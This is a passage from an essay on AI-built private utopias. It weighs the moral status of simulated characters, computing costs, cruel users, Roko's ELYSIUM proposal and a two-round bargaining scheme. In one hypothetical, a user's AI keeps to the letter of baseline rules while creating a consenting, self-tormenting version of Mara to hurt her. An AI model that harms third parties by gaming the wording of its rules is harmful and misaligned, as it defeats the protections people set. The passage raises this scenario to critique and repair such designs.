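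In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), Bradley and Saad warn that AI development could create unaligned systems or mistreat systems that deserve moral consideration. An AI could be perfectly aligned with Mara and still cause such systems to be mistreated. Yampolskiy's 2019 paper allows users to be malevolent, but he told Lex Fridman that a game in which children are literally tortured seems unethical. That limit has to apply to Mara's wishes, whatever her idealised values turn out to be.

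Requiring every character to consent to being created would do little to ensure that their lives are good, because an AI could design a servant who is delighted to serve. Banning such characters would also be a loss if they would have enjoyed their lives. A safer rule would keep characters simple enough that they are unlikely to be conscious, and let Mara find her deeper friendships with real people.

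### The cost of private universes

Someone who wants to maximize wellbeing could object that private universes waste resources on people whose preferences take a lot to satisfy. Yampolskiy cites Bostrom's estimate that the energy in our galactic supercluster could support trillions of simulated universes. One trillion would give each of eight billion people 125 universes.

That is little help while computing power is scarce. A village of Mara and 200 equally detailed neighbours would need about 200 times as much computing power as Mara alone. Simple characters would need far less and would be less likely to suffer. But they would also be easier company, so using them could create the same pull towards an undemanding world that changed Mara's values in the model.

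### Users who want to harm others

Private universes would satisfy some cruel wishes harmlessly if the victims are not conscious. Yampolskiy admits that people with extreme preferences might still try to sabotage other universes or the physical world. He expects the physical world to be easier to secure once most people have left it. Rodley would spread power among many stakeholders and add safeguards that nobody can change, because everyone in a virtual society depends on whoever owns the computers.

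*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) also recommends separate utopias based on what each person would ideally want. Baseline rules would forbid unwanted torture and the use of a utopia as a weapon. A critic objected that a clever AI could obey such rules and still hurt someone. Suppose Bob believes heretics must suffer and considers Mara a heretic. His AI could create a woman Mara might have become. This woman believes she has a duty to exist and consents to her creation. Her torment comes from her own guilt, so nobody tortures her. If Mara regards this woman as a version of herself, Bob's AI has hurt Mara without entering her utopia.

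One reply is to hide Mara's existence from Bob's AI. But Bob remembers her, and if the AI erased those memories, it would change the person whose values it is meant to serve. Another is to let anyone stop a simulation by destroying an equal amount of their own resources. But people with modest needs could then destroy what others own. If ten people each have 1,000 units and need only 100, they can spend the other 9,000 to destroy everything owned by nine other people with 1,000 units each.

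A more mathematical approach settles the universes by bargaining, in two rounds. The first round ignores each person's wishes about other people's experiences, by treating those wishes as already granted. If *x*ᵢ stands for person *i*'s own experiences, *x*₋ᵢ for everyone else's and *y* for the rest of the world, the person's utility function *u* becomes

*D*ᵢ*u*(*x*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ, *y*) = max over *x*′ of *u*(*x*ᵢ, *x*′, *y*).

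Say Bob rates his universe at 50, plus another 30 if Mara suffers. The first round scores that universe at 80 whether she suffers or not, so demanding her suffering gains him nothing. The second round uses everyone's real utilities, with the first result as the fallback if they can't agree. Bob would now need Mara's agreement to hurt her. The first round also set aside Mara's concern for her sister, but that concern can count again in the second, because her sister would agree to being helped.

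The method fails if Bob wishes to experience a perfect simulation of Mara in pain, because that simulation is part of his own experiences, which the first round leaves to him. A suggested repair is to disregard all wishes about running another user's mind. The AI would then have to recognise Mara's mind in any program that runs it, including an altered copy, and nobody has a complete theory of how to do that.
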